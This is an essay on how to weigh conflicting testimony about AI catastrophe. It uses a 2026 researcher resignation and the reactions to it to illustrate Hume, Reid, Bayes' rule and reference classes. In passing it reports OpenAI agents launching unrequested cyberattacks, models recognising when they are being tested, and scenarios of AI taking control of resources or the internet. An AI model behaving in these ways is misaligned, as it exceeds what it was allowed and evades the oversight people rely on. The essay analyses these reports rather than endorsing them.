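# Weighing testimony about AI catastrophe when the sources are unreliable

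## The warnings, the people who give them, and the tools for weighing testimony

In philosophy, testimony is a statement offered to others as a reason to believe what it says. Most of what people believe about distant countries, medicines or the past rests on testimony, as does nearly everything the public believes about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a catastrophe. Few people have trained a large AI model or tested one for dangerous behaviour. Everyone else has to decide how far to believe those who have, as well as the many commentators with less direct experience, and these people contradict one another. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained that media coverage leaves the public "uncomfortably short on answers".

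"AI catastrophe" here means human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or mass death caused by AI. Speakers often switch between the three. In industry slang, p(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes such a catastrophe, but the definition and time span vary by speaker.

### The Coxon episode of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and explained why in seven posts on X. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses humans in every capacity, and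 it would be self-improving if it did the research that produced its own successors.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon's argument was narrower than the slogan. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He said that researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making that decision alone. He wrote about his colleagues in another post, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced. He said that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the decade is out, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private.

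A senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), then agreed in public. "Jacob is correct here," he replied; "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed the account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

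The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press count in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Five days later the first post alone had 169 million views and 164,000 reposts, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the software blogger paddo. Earlier warnings of the same kind drew far fewer views. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, with its complaint that safety had taken second place to products, drew about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg counts Coxon's as at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement over safety since 2023. He attributes its reach largely to timing, since by September most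 Americans already opposed new data centres near their homes. He also points out that self-reinforcing attention can spread a false warning just as easily as a true one, so the view count is evidence about the public mood but not about whether AI is dangerous.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to paddo. The same day, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks. A day earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had given two reasons for alarm. The first was AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, which he wrote had drastically sped up progress since roughly that summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) launched cyberattacks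 on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

Coxon and Amodei disagree about the remedy. Coxon thought the situation might call for a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. Amodei wants slower progress, with outside evaluators working inside each company, and says explicitly that this does not mean halting model training. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Karpf was less impressed, and asked why the industry should police itself when the man proposing the rules runs the company that is winning the race.

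Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty. On 14 September, President Donald Trump declared himself "the Hoax Buster" on his own social network. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes the post, which defines the hoax as "That AI is going to take over, consume, and destroy the World". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported that he also described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy" and presented himself as a sufficient guardrail.

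### Who is speaking, and what each is placed to know

A warning like Coxon's combines several kinds of claims. Some are about what people inside the companies believe, what unreleased models do in tests, or how well present safety methods work. A person in the right job can observe all of these. The most disputed claim is about what much more capable systems will do in the future, which nobody has observed. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether Coxon is "credible" in general, because he may be an excellent witness to some of his claims and not a witness to others at all.

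**Current and former staff.** Coxon is well placed to report what his colleagues think, and Hubinger's "we really do" comes close to confirming it directly. Both statements concern belief, though, and the staff could all be sincerely wrong. Coxon can also describe how the models behave. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that models which know when someone is testing them are now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

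Coxon is a weaker witness on careless safety practice than the headlines suggested. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that racing would lead to it. He had been there for four months, working on pretraining rather than safety. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer mocked the confidence of someone "six weeks on the job". Four months is the better figure to use because it comes from Coxon's own interview, but it still means he spent most of the "three years" at OpenAI. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep), and he still holds equity in OpenAI.

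Safety staff know more than Coxon about the state of alignment. A current Anthropic safety researcher wrote, in a post that The Code reprinted, that existing methods can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align them. The researcher added that the plan, insofar as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors. This researcher works on the problem every day, and other specialists can check a good part of the account. Former staff can speak more freely, but what they know goes out of date within months.

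**Company leaders** have a broader view than any single researcher because they see unreleased models, incident reports, budgets, and dealings with governments and rivals. When Amodei writes that AI has begun to speed up AI research at Anthropic, he is reporting what he can observe. When he worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), he is forecasting, and his position helps him much less with that. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be terrible but not extinction. His best-known estimate, a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", is also not necessarily about extinction. He gave it in 2025, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Leaders also have the most to sell, and sceptics have long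 charged that talk of extinction is a form of marketing.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board the day after Coxon resigned, made a more careful statement. He wrote that if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and that if that happens "most people could die". Each outcome has its own condition, and he expects the first but says only that the second could happen. Summarizing this as "OpenAI board member predicts doom" leaves out the conditions and the difference in confidence.

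**Academics** bring knowledge of how the technology works and, usually, some distance from the companies. The most prominent is Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, and who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about risk. Hinton is very well qualified to explain how such networks learn, but that expertise may not carry over to forecasting whether humanity survives, and his own estimates have varied. Lichtenberg gives his estimate as 10% to 20% for "AI-driven catastrophe"; Axios gives the same range for extinction. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as calling 10% within 20 years a reasonable figure for AI wiping out humanity, and also as saying in April 2024 that he thinks the existential risk is above 50%. None of this is dishonest, but "Hinton says 10%" is poor testimony unless it specifies the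 outcome and the timeframe.

**Campaigners** mostly argue from reasoning anyone can read and have no special access to the laboratories. Bensinger and colleagues write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years. Their claim is far stronger than Hubinger's: if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the *expected* outcome is human extinction. They reason that AI capability has no ceiling at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong goals, and that such a system would be lethal. They offer long familiarity with the argument and its objections, but they depend on published material for events inside the companies. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) cites the companies' own disclosures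 and outside investigations in its review of the summer's incidents, so it adds no new first-hand account of them.

**Sceptical researchers and commentators** are often in a similar position, outside the laboratories and working from the public record. That is enough for some purposes, such as noticing that a term has no definition. Benthall (2026) makes this complaint in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. Benthall treats risk as a product of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. What is exposed is clear (every human life), but "AI" is too vague to name a hazard. The objection applies to a bare p(doom) figure. It applies less to Amodei's botnet or the Anthropic researcher's account of alignment, which both name a mechanism.

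The computer scientist Cal Newport was less surprised by Coxon than by the people who agreed with him. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he remembers hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, goes further and calls Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous". That judgment is also testimony, because it expresses a very low credence about the future, which neither Hamiel nor Hubinger has observed.

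**Politicians** are in a position to know what governments will do, and sometimes what intelligence agencies have told them, but most of what they say about the technical question is secondhand. Sanders was open about this, remarking that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger. He is therefore repeating Coxon's and Hubinger's testimony, and anyone who has already heard them learns little more about AI from him. A listener can learn a good deal from Trump's post about American policy that week, but its value as evidence about superintelligence depends, as with all the other testimony, on how he would know.

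### When a statement alone justifies belief

That question rests on an old philosophical dispute about whether you are entitled to believe what a stranger tells you when you have no other evidence.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1748 that trust in testimony has to be earned, because nothing in the nature of a statement ties it to the truth. We rely on witnesses because experience has shown that their reports usually match the facts, just as it has shown that smoke goes with fire. Where experience shows that a kind of witness is often wrong, we should believe that kind of witness less. Hume famously used this argument against reports of miracles. Philosophers call the position reductionism because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of ordinary observation.

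Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, replied in 1764 that if we learned to trust from experience, small children would be the most suspicious people, because they have the least experience, and trust would grow with age. In fact, children believe almost everything they are told and learn doubt later. Reid concluded that people have a natural disposition to tell the truth and a matching disposition to believe what others tell them, and that experience then restrains the disposition to believe.

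The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady rebuilt this view in *Testimony* (1992) with a sharper argument. Hume says that we have observed reports to match the facts, but any one person has checked only a tiny fraction of the reports they rely on. If "we" means humanity at large, the justification is circular, because each of us knows of humanity's observations only from what other people have told us. Coady also argued that any society with a shared language must have somewhat reliable reports. He found a society whose reports bore no relation to the facts barely conceivable, because nobody could learn what its words meant.

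Reductionists have a decent answer to the circle. In the 1990s, Elizabeth Fricker gave up trying to justify testimony in general and asked only that hearers assess whether the particular speaker is sincere and competent on the subject. She thought that default trust without such monitoring was a licence for gullibility. Defenders of Reid and Coady reply that the default trust these philosophers supported lasts only until the hearer has a reason for doubt.

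The dispute hardly matters for directions to the railway station, since both sides end up following them. It also matters less for AI than it might seem, because Coxon is not the only speaker. If Coxon were, Reid's followers would believe the testimony and Hume's would withhold belief. But Reid's default trust extends equally to Hubinger and Hamiel, who cannot both be right. A credible contradiction is a reason for doubt that suspends the default, so someone who goes on believing whichever of them spoke first is no longer following Reid.

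Hume's approach also has a problem, because it requires a record of past reports that matched the facts, and no speaker, alarmed or calm, can have one on AI-caused extinction. The listener has to use a record from related subjects, such as earlier forecasts of what AI would be able to do, and then judge how relevant it is to extinction. Whichever philosopher the listener starts from, once the speakers disagree, the listener has to ask who knows what, how they know it, and what they would have said if the truth were different.

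### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory turns that last question into arithmetic. A *credence* is how strongly someone believes a claim, as a probability from 0 to 1. The *prior* is the credence a listener holds before hearing a given piece of testimony, and the *posterior* is the credence they should hold afterwards. The rule that connects them bears the name of Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English minister, and is easiest to use with odds: the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

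posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the testimony if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the listener was equally likely to hear the testimony either way, so it should not change their confidence in the claim.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by some agreed date if development goes on as it is now. The listener then hears a warning that is three times as likely to be given if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

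- Prior odds: 0.02 / 0.98, or 1 to 49.
- Multiply by 3: the posterior odds are 3 to 49.
- Convert back to a probability: 3 / (3 + 49) = 3/52, about 5.8%.

The 2% is an illustration, picked because it is small and easy to work with. It is not an estimate of the risk. The later examples use the same figure so that only the testimony changes between them.

Counting cases shows why the answer is so much lower than many people expect. Suppose the claim is true in 20 of 1,000 situations like this one, and a listener hears such a warning in 60% of the true cases and 20% of the false ones, a ratio of 3. That makes 12 warnings in the true cases and 196 in the false ones, so 12 of the 208 warnings are right, which is again about 5.8%. The warning nearly triples the listener's credence, but the claim is still improbable. People who overestimate the probability have usually ignored the 20% and focused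 on the 60%, reasoning that an insider would surely speak up if the danger were real.

The same formula applies to reassurance. If a sceptic's dismissal is three times as probable when the claim is false as when it is true, the ratio is one third, and a probability of 2% falls to about 0.7%. The ratio is near 1 for a politician who would have called the claim a hoax, or a campaigner who would have sounded the alarm, whatever the facts.

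The philosophers' disagreement can be roughly put in these terms. A follower of Hume keeps the ratio near 1 until the speaker's record justifies a higher one, while a follower of Reid starts it well above 1 and lowers it as reasons for doubt emerge. Bayes' rule does not settle which of them is right, because the ratio is one of its inputs.

Weighing testimony by its likelihood ratio guards against the common mistake of adopting a speaker's probability as one's own. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% reflects his own prior and his own evidence. For anyone else, his statement of that figure is one more piece of testimony, with its own likelihood ratio. A listener who began at 2% would need a ratio of about 5.4 to reach 10%, and 49 to reach even odds.

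## How improbable the claim is before anyone testifies

Every result in those examples depends on the listener's starting probability of 2%. A listener who starts at 1 in 10,000 and hears the same warning ends at about 3 in 10,000, which most people would treat as negligible. Much of the disagreement over AI catastrophe is about this starting probability, even when it sounds like a disagreement about who is honest. A sceptic can grant that Coxon is sincere and well informed and still not believe him, because if the starting probability is low enough, no ordinary witness can make the claim likely.

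### Hume's miracle and Price's lottery

Hume, in *Of Miracles*, imagined hearing from someone who had seen a dead man come back to life. He would ask whether it was less probable that the man had come back or that the witness was lying or mistaken, and reject the less probable explanation. On this rule, testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event. Hume would therefore reject the witness's report, because people lie and make mistakes every day and all experience suggests that the dead don't return.

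The rule works well for yes-or-no reports. Suppose a genetic condition affects one person in a million, and a test for it gives the wrong answer once in a thousand. Among a million people the test will produce about a thousand false positives and one true positive, so a positive result is almost certainly wrong. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, discusses a test of this kind and credits Hume with spotting what psychologists now call the base rate fallacy, in which people trust the individual result and forget how rare the condition is.

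Richard Price, the Welsh minister who had prepared Bayes's work for publication, replied to Hume in 1767. He asked his readers to imagine a newspaper that is right two times in three and, like most newspapers, mainly reports uncommon events, such as a man reaching his hundredth year, another being killed by lightning, or a woman having triplets. Each event is far less probable than a mistake by the newspaper, so under Hume's rule we would reject every report, even though two-thirds of them are true by assumption. A lottery is a stronger example, because the odds against any particular draw are enormous and people still rightly believe the published result.

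In *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), John Earman shows how the two cases differ with two calculations that go back to the French mathematician Laplace. Suppose a witness is wrong one time in ten.

- **A lottery with 1,000 tickets.** The witness reports that ticket 79 won, which had a prior of 1 in 1,000. For this report to be false, the witness must make a mistake (1 in 10) and must also happen on 79 out of the 999 wrong numbers. A false report of 79 therefore has a probability of only 1 in 9,990. The likelihood ratio is nearly 9,000, and the listener should be 90% confident that 79 won.
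- **An urn with one white ball and 999 black ones.** The witness reports a white ball, which also had a prior of 1 in 1,000. This time there is only one way to be wrong, so every mistake about a black ball comes out as "white". A false report of white has a probability of 1 in 10 and the ratio is 9. The listener's credence should be 1 in 112, or less than 1%.

Two reports with the same prior and the same witness can differ in how likely they are to be true, because people make some false reports more often than others. Hume compared the probability of the event with the chance of any false report, when he should have used the chance of a false report of that very event, and Millican rewrites Hume's maxim accordingly. Price made the opposite mistake. He thought that if a witness is right nine times in ten, anything the witness reports is 90% likely to be true. He applied this to a report that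 the one black ball had been drawn from a heap with 99 white ones, but the probability that such a report is true is only about 8%.

Price saw that the content of a report can change how far we should trust it. We believe a report that number 1500 came first out of the lottery, but hesitate if the reported number is 1. The two results are equally improbable, but number 1 is the kind of result someone might invent to "draw attention and excite wonder".

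A warning that AI will kill everyone is more like the white ball than ticket 79. The message is simple and dramatic, and people can arrive at it for many reasons unrelated to whether it is true. The same goes for the message that the danger is all hype. A report of a particular event is more like ticket 79. When Amodei says that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had chosen, he picks out one incident from countless others he could have imagined or misremembered. A listener can reasonably believe him about the incident and still doubt his forecasts.

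### Extraordinary claims and extraordinary evidence

In 1979, the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised a slogan version of Hume's comparison, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", while discussing topics such as levitation and alien visitors. *Extraordinary evidence*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, defines the term in a way that fits Bayes' rule, as evidence that turns a highly unlikely event into a likely one. By that standard, a claim with a prior of 1 in 10,000 needs a likelihood ratio of about 10,000.

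Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary" in his slogan, and that people now use it to dismiss whatever strikes them as odd. He cites the hypothesis that an impact from space caused a sudden cooling about 12,900 years ago. Critics called it an extraordinary claim even though sediments of the right age contain iridium, glass spherules and signs of widespread fire. Deming takes a stricter definition from Hume, under which a claim is extraordinary only if a mass of observations contradicts that specific claim. A piece of lead hanging in the air after you let go of it would be extraordinary, because people have seen lead fall innumerable times. A flying machine was never extraordinary in this sense, because the stones people had seen fall had no engines or wings.

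By Deming's test, AI catastrophe is a novel claim but not an extraordinary one, because nobody has watched a thousand superintelligences emerge and leave humanity alone. But the test is too lenient on novel claims, as Deming's treatment of cold fusion shows. He would set aside earlier failed experiments if they differed from a new one in even one respect, and count a single positive result as one to nothing in favour. Yet physicists had good reason to doubt cold fusion before the new experiment because of what they already knew about atomic nuclei. General knowledge can make a claim improbable even without many identical counterexamples, and this applies both to claims that AI will cause a catastrophe and to claims that it won't.

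In *Epistemics*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) applies Sagan's slogan, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that takes AI risk very seriously. He lists several of the movement's claims that most observers find extraordinary. They include the claims that humanity faces very high existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), that this risk may soon fall by many orders of magnitude, and that AI and the world economy can be expected to grow very fast. Thorstad argues that people who make such claims "owe us many excellent reasons", and that it is not enough to show that the claims are possible or that a few considerations favour them.

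Neither of Thorstad's two worked examples is about AI. In one, the economist Robin Hanson concludes that some dramatic UFO sightings may well involve real and amazing devices, made by secret groups on Earth or beyond it. Thorstad objects that Hanson dismissed the ordinary explanation of observer error with hardly any argument. In the other, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, claims that the Bank of Japan's tight monetary policy had cost the country trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky had relied on economics blogs, and even Scott Sumner, the blogger he cited as an authority, thought the figure was too high.

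These are fair criticisms of two influential people, and a listener might well trust their judgment less, but they don't help the listener set a prior for AI catastrophe. Thorstad's essay calls high existential risk extraordinary because most observers regard it that way, which is the use of the word that Deming objects to. Anyone who wants a low prior has to justify it, and may need to revise it as the world changes. In 2023, Thorstad treated very fast growth in AI as a claim that still needed evidence. Three years later, Amodei reported that AI had drastically sped up the development of its own successors.

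### Hanson's model of a disaster warning

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about Sagan's slogan in 2007. Yudkowsky thought it applied to claims with a very low prior, such as extrasensory perception. When researchers report tiny statistical traces of it, he argued, we reject the claim mainly because it is so improbable to begin with, and only secondarily because the researchers might be fooling themselves. Hanson thought the slogan applied to subjects on which people too easily claim more than their evidence justifies. In terms of Bayes' rule, his view concerns how often people make such claims when they are false, rather than the prior odds.

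*A Model of Extraordinary Claims* (Hanson, 2007) compares the two effects using a mathematical model of a person who warns of a coming disaster.

1. **Large disasters are rarer than small ones.** The chance that a disaster's severity exceeds *x* is proportional to *x*<sup>−*v*</sup>. Writing the magnitude as *y* = log *x*, the prior probability of a magnitude is proportional to *e*<sup>−*vy*</sup>. A higher *v* means that big disasters are rarer.
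2. **The claimer receives a signal.** The signal *s* scatters around the true magnitude with standard deviation *d*. Because big disasters are rare, a large signal is more often an overestimate than an underestimate, and a rational claimer shades it down to a best estimate of *z* = *s* − *vd*².
3. **The claimer makes an announcement, *z*′, which may differ from *z*.** Two things reward the claimer. One is attention, which rises with the size of the announced disaster at a rate *a*. The other is accuracy: the claimer earns more the higher the probability they had given to whatever magnitude occurs.
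4. **The claimer is imperfectly rational.** Announcements with a higher total reward are more likely, and a number *r* measures how strongly the claimer favours them.

The announcements then follow a bell curve with standard deviation *c*, centred on *z* + *b*, where *b* is the bias that attention produces. The algebra gives *b* = *ad*² and *c* = *d*/√*r*. A listener who knows all these numbers should take the announcement and correct it twice:

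best estimate of the magnitude = *z*′ − *b* − *vc*²

The listener subtracts *b* because the claimer exaggerates to get attention, which was Hanson's reason for scepticism. The listener subtracts *vc*² because the claimer is erratic, and an erratic announcement of a big disaster is more likely to be too high than too low. This second correction is the part of the model closest to Yudkowsky's point about low priors. (Hanson's post has *d* and *c* unsquared in the corrections for rarity, but the algebra requires their squares.)

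For example, let *v* and *d* both be 1, *a* be 0.5 and *r* be 4. Then *b* is 0.5 and *vc*² is 0.25, so the listener subtracts 0.75 from the logarithm, which means multiplying the severity by about 0.47. The listener's best estimate should be about 470,000 deaths if the claimer warns of a million, and about 470 million if the claimer warns of a billion. The listener reduces the claim by the same proportion however large the disaster, because a claimer who reports *z*′ has already allowed for the rarity of large ones.

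Hanson suspected that attention mattered more than irrationality in practice, but acknowledged that he had not shown this. He also accepted that the results might differ under other assumptions, for example if attention grew more slowly as claims became more extreme. The formula also covers people who are rewarded for making the danger sound small. Their *a* is negative, so the listener should adjust their estimates upwards.

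Human extinction fits the model badly. It is the worst disaster possible for humanity, so nobody can exaggerate by claiming something worse, and a pattern that holds for floods and wars need not extend to it. The claimer in the model also has a real signal of known accuracy, but a main point of disagreement is whether anyone has such a signal about superintelligence.

### Which past cases to count

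In practice, people estimate how rare a kind of disaster is by counting past cases. The share of cases in which it happened is its base rate, and the set of cases is the *reference class*. The estimate depends heavily on which set they choose. Hume wrote about an Indian prince who refused to believe that water could freeze, and Hume thought he had reasoned correctly. The prince had never seen water freeze, but all his experience came from a hot country.

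**Failed prophecies of the end of the world** give the lowest estimate of the probability. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) traces the first popular fear of a technological apocalypse to the years after the First World War, when nearly every Western thinker began to worry that the next war would destroy civilisation. In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, the economist Jeffrey Miron lists recent warnings about AI and writes that "we have heard this before". His first example is the 1946 warning from Einstein's committee of atomic scientists that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization".

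Laplace proposed that if something has failed to happen *n* times in a row, the chance that it happens next time is 1 in *n* + 2. A hundred failed prophecies would give about 1%, and ten thousand would give about 0.01%. So the answer depends heavily on whether we count every sect that ever named a date. It also depends on what counts as failure. Civilisation survived the Second World War, but the people who in 1919 feared another industrial war were not foolish. The atomic scientists' "surely" looks overconfident, but the weapons still exist. And someone who correctly warns of a 10% risk will see nothing happen nine times out of ten.

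**Technology panics** are a broader class. Victorian doctors speculated that the jolting of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers came to fear overhead wires in the 1880s after the wires killed a series of people. Neither fear involved the end of humanity, and nobody seems to have suggested how a railway could cause it. These cases are good evidence that people misjudge the everyday harms of new inventions, but they provide little evidence about how often much larger harms occur.

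**Expert warnings of specific hazards** have a much better record, though the best-known count has to be interpreted carefully. Hansen and Tickner looked for cases in which governments had regulated a danger that turned out not to exist in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a review for the European Environment Agency. They searched the literature for terms such as "false positives", "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a handful of publications, and compared each one with the scientific evidence, starting with reviews by international bodies.

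A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later science gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the suspected risk was absent. Four of the 88 cases qualified: the American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976, the 1977 warning labels on saccharin, the US regulator's reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a blight returned. The danger was real in about a third of the 88, including acid rain, and the science was still unsettled in another third. The rest included alarms that never led to regulation and cases in which avoiding one risk would have created another.

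Hansen and Tickner's review counts four false positives among 88 cases, but this does not mean that 5% of all warnings are false, because the review only considered warnings that somebody had already called false. Its definition of a false positive also excludes false warnings that governments ignored. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism is on the list, but the review does not count it as a false positive because health agencies never restricted the vaccine. A parent deciding whether to believe the claim would have wanted to count it. More usefully, the review found that about a third of the warnings that critics had singled out as baseless concerned real dangers. But a list compiled this way cannot support the review's conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with neglected warnings.

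The swine flu case also shows that experts can go wrong with a reference class of their own. When a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one reason officials gave for acting was that no new strain of flu had ever appeared without a major epidemic. That record was short, and no epidemic followed.

**Species that met a more capable competitor** make up the most frightening class. Neanderthals died out after modern humans spread into Europe, and every other human species has also gone extinct. If the class contains only our closest relatives, the extinction rate is 100%. If it contains all mammals since 1500, the rate is a few per cent at most. The comparison applies only if AI becomes more capable than people and escapes their control, so the rate has to be multiplied by the probability of that. People also design AI and can test it first, which Neanderthals could not do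 with modern humans.

Base rates for warnings and base rates for events also enter Bayes' rule at different points. If 1% of prophecies of doom come true, 1% is the right credence *after* hearing a typical prophecy, because every case counted already includes a prophecy. A listener who takes 1% as a prior and raises it on hearing Coxon counts the warning twice. The listener should adjust the figure only for whatever makes Coxon a better or worse witness than the typical prophet. The record of displaced species does not depend on anyone having given a warning, so a listener can use it as a prior and then update on Coxon's testimony.

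Freitas Groff (2023) compared many reference classes and several ways of combining them. The priors for human extinction caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. The priors for AGI gaining control over the resources that humans now hold run from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. The prior therefore depends on the outcome as well as the reference class. On these averages, losing control over resources is at least four times as probable as extinction, so asking only about "doom" mixes up two outcomes with very different probabilities.

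Here is what the same warning, with a likelihood ratio of 3, does to four different priors for extinction:

| Prior | Credence after the warning | Ratio needed to reach even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (lowest in Freitas Groff) | 0.03% | 9,999 |
| 2% (the earlier illustration) | 5.8% | 49 |
| 4% (highest average in Freitas Groff) | 11.1% | 24 |
| 1 in 6 (highest in Freitas Groff) | 37.5% | 5 |

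A listener who cannot decide between reference classes can give each a weight and take the average, but the most alarming class then tends to dominate. Someone who is 90% confident that the right figure is 1 in 10,000, and gives the other 10% to 1 in 6, has a prior of about 1.7%, and nearly all of it comes from the class they think is probably wrong. A listener can justify a prior close to 1 in 10,000 only if they are almost certain that the alarming class is irrelevant.

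### "Past doomsayers were wrong"

Many people argue directly from past mistakes without doing the counting. In *the doomers were right*, algon33 sets out the usual argument before answering it. The argument is that people said television would destroy reading and coffee shops would destroy the social order, but the world has thrived, so we should be very wary of anyone who wants to halt a new technology. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also appeals to earlier misplaced fears. It says the question is "not whether they are right, since they are not", and moves on to why people make such claims.

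In *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander looked for a valid argument in the claim that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and so AI will be safe too. One false alarm about coffee shows only that people can fear harmless things. He considered whether the argument was shorthand for the principle that most technologies turn out fine, but people also make it with overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. He also considered whether people meant that the world never ends. But the predictions in these examples were not about the end of the world, and many predictions of mass death have come true, among which he includes the Second World War and AIDS.

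A better version of the argument would be a rule of thumb that most alarms strangers raise come to nothing, especially when the strangers have something to sell. This rule is sensible, but it belongs in the likelihood ratio, which it lowers towards 1. It doesn't imply that the disaster is less likely than it was before anyone spoke.

Past mistakes also have to be mistakes about the same thing. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would misuse it. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, in *machines of ruthless efficiency*, recalls wanting to argue on Google's behalf that this caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 then did "exactly zero damage", so he was right. But he now thinks he was right "for the wrong reasons". The model was harmless because it was incompetent, and the people who worried about what later models could do had a better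 case than he did. The GPT-2 episode is evidence that OpenAI misjudged one weak model. It is not much evidence about strong ones. (What such episodes do to people's willingness to listen next time is a separate matter.)

Extinction raises a further problem, because no one survives to record that a warning of it was correct. Imagine 1,000 worlds, half of them safe and half dangerous, each of which hears ten warnings of extinction. All ten are false in the safe worlds, but in the dangerous ones each warning has a 10% chance of being right, so only about 174 of the 500 dangerous worlds are still inhabited at the end. Historians in every surviving world, safe or dangerous, find a record of ten false alarms, so they cannot tell from its contents which kind of world they live in.

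The survivors can still learn something from having survived. In this example, 674 worlds are left and only 174 of them are dangerous, so a historian who knew the set-up would put the chance of living in a dangerous world at about 26%, down from 50%. Philosophers dispute whether the same reasoning works when there is only one world and nobody could have observed the other result. Either way, the survivorship point only weakens the case for complacency and gives no reason to think the danger is high. It also applies only to extinction. If AI had taken permanent control of humanity or killed a tenth of it, many people would be left to remember who had predicted it, so the absence of any such event is real evidence, though the record is short.

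### Whether any reference class will do

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) reject attempts to estimate the probability of extinction by AI. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of similar crashes, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to be used this way. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid using the laws of physics, but there is no comparable theory of advanced AI. That leaves personal judgment, and they think that putting a number on it makes a guess look like a measurement. They write that if they announced an 80% probability that aliens would land within ten years, readers would ask for evidence, and they want people to treat p(doom) figures the same way.

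They also make a political argument. A government that restricts what people may do has to be able to justify itself to them, whereas a tipster at the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain the odds to anyone. In a liberal democracy, the government should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

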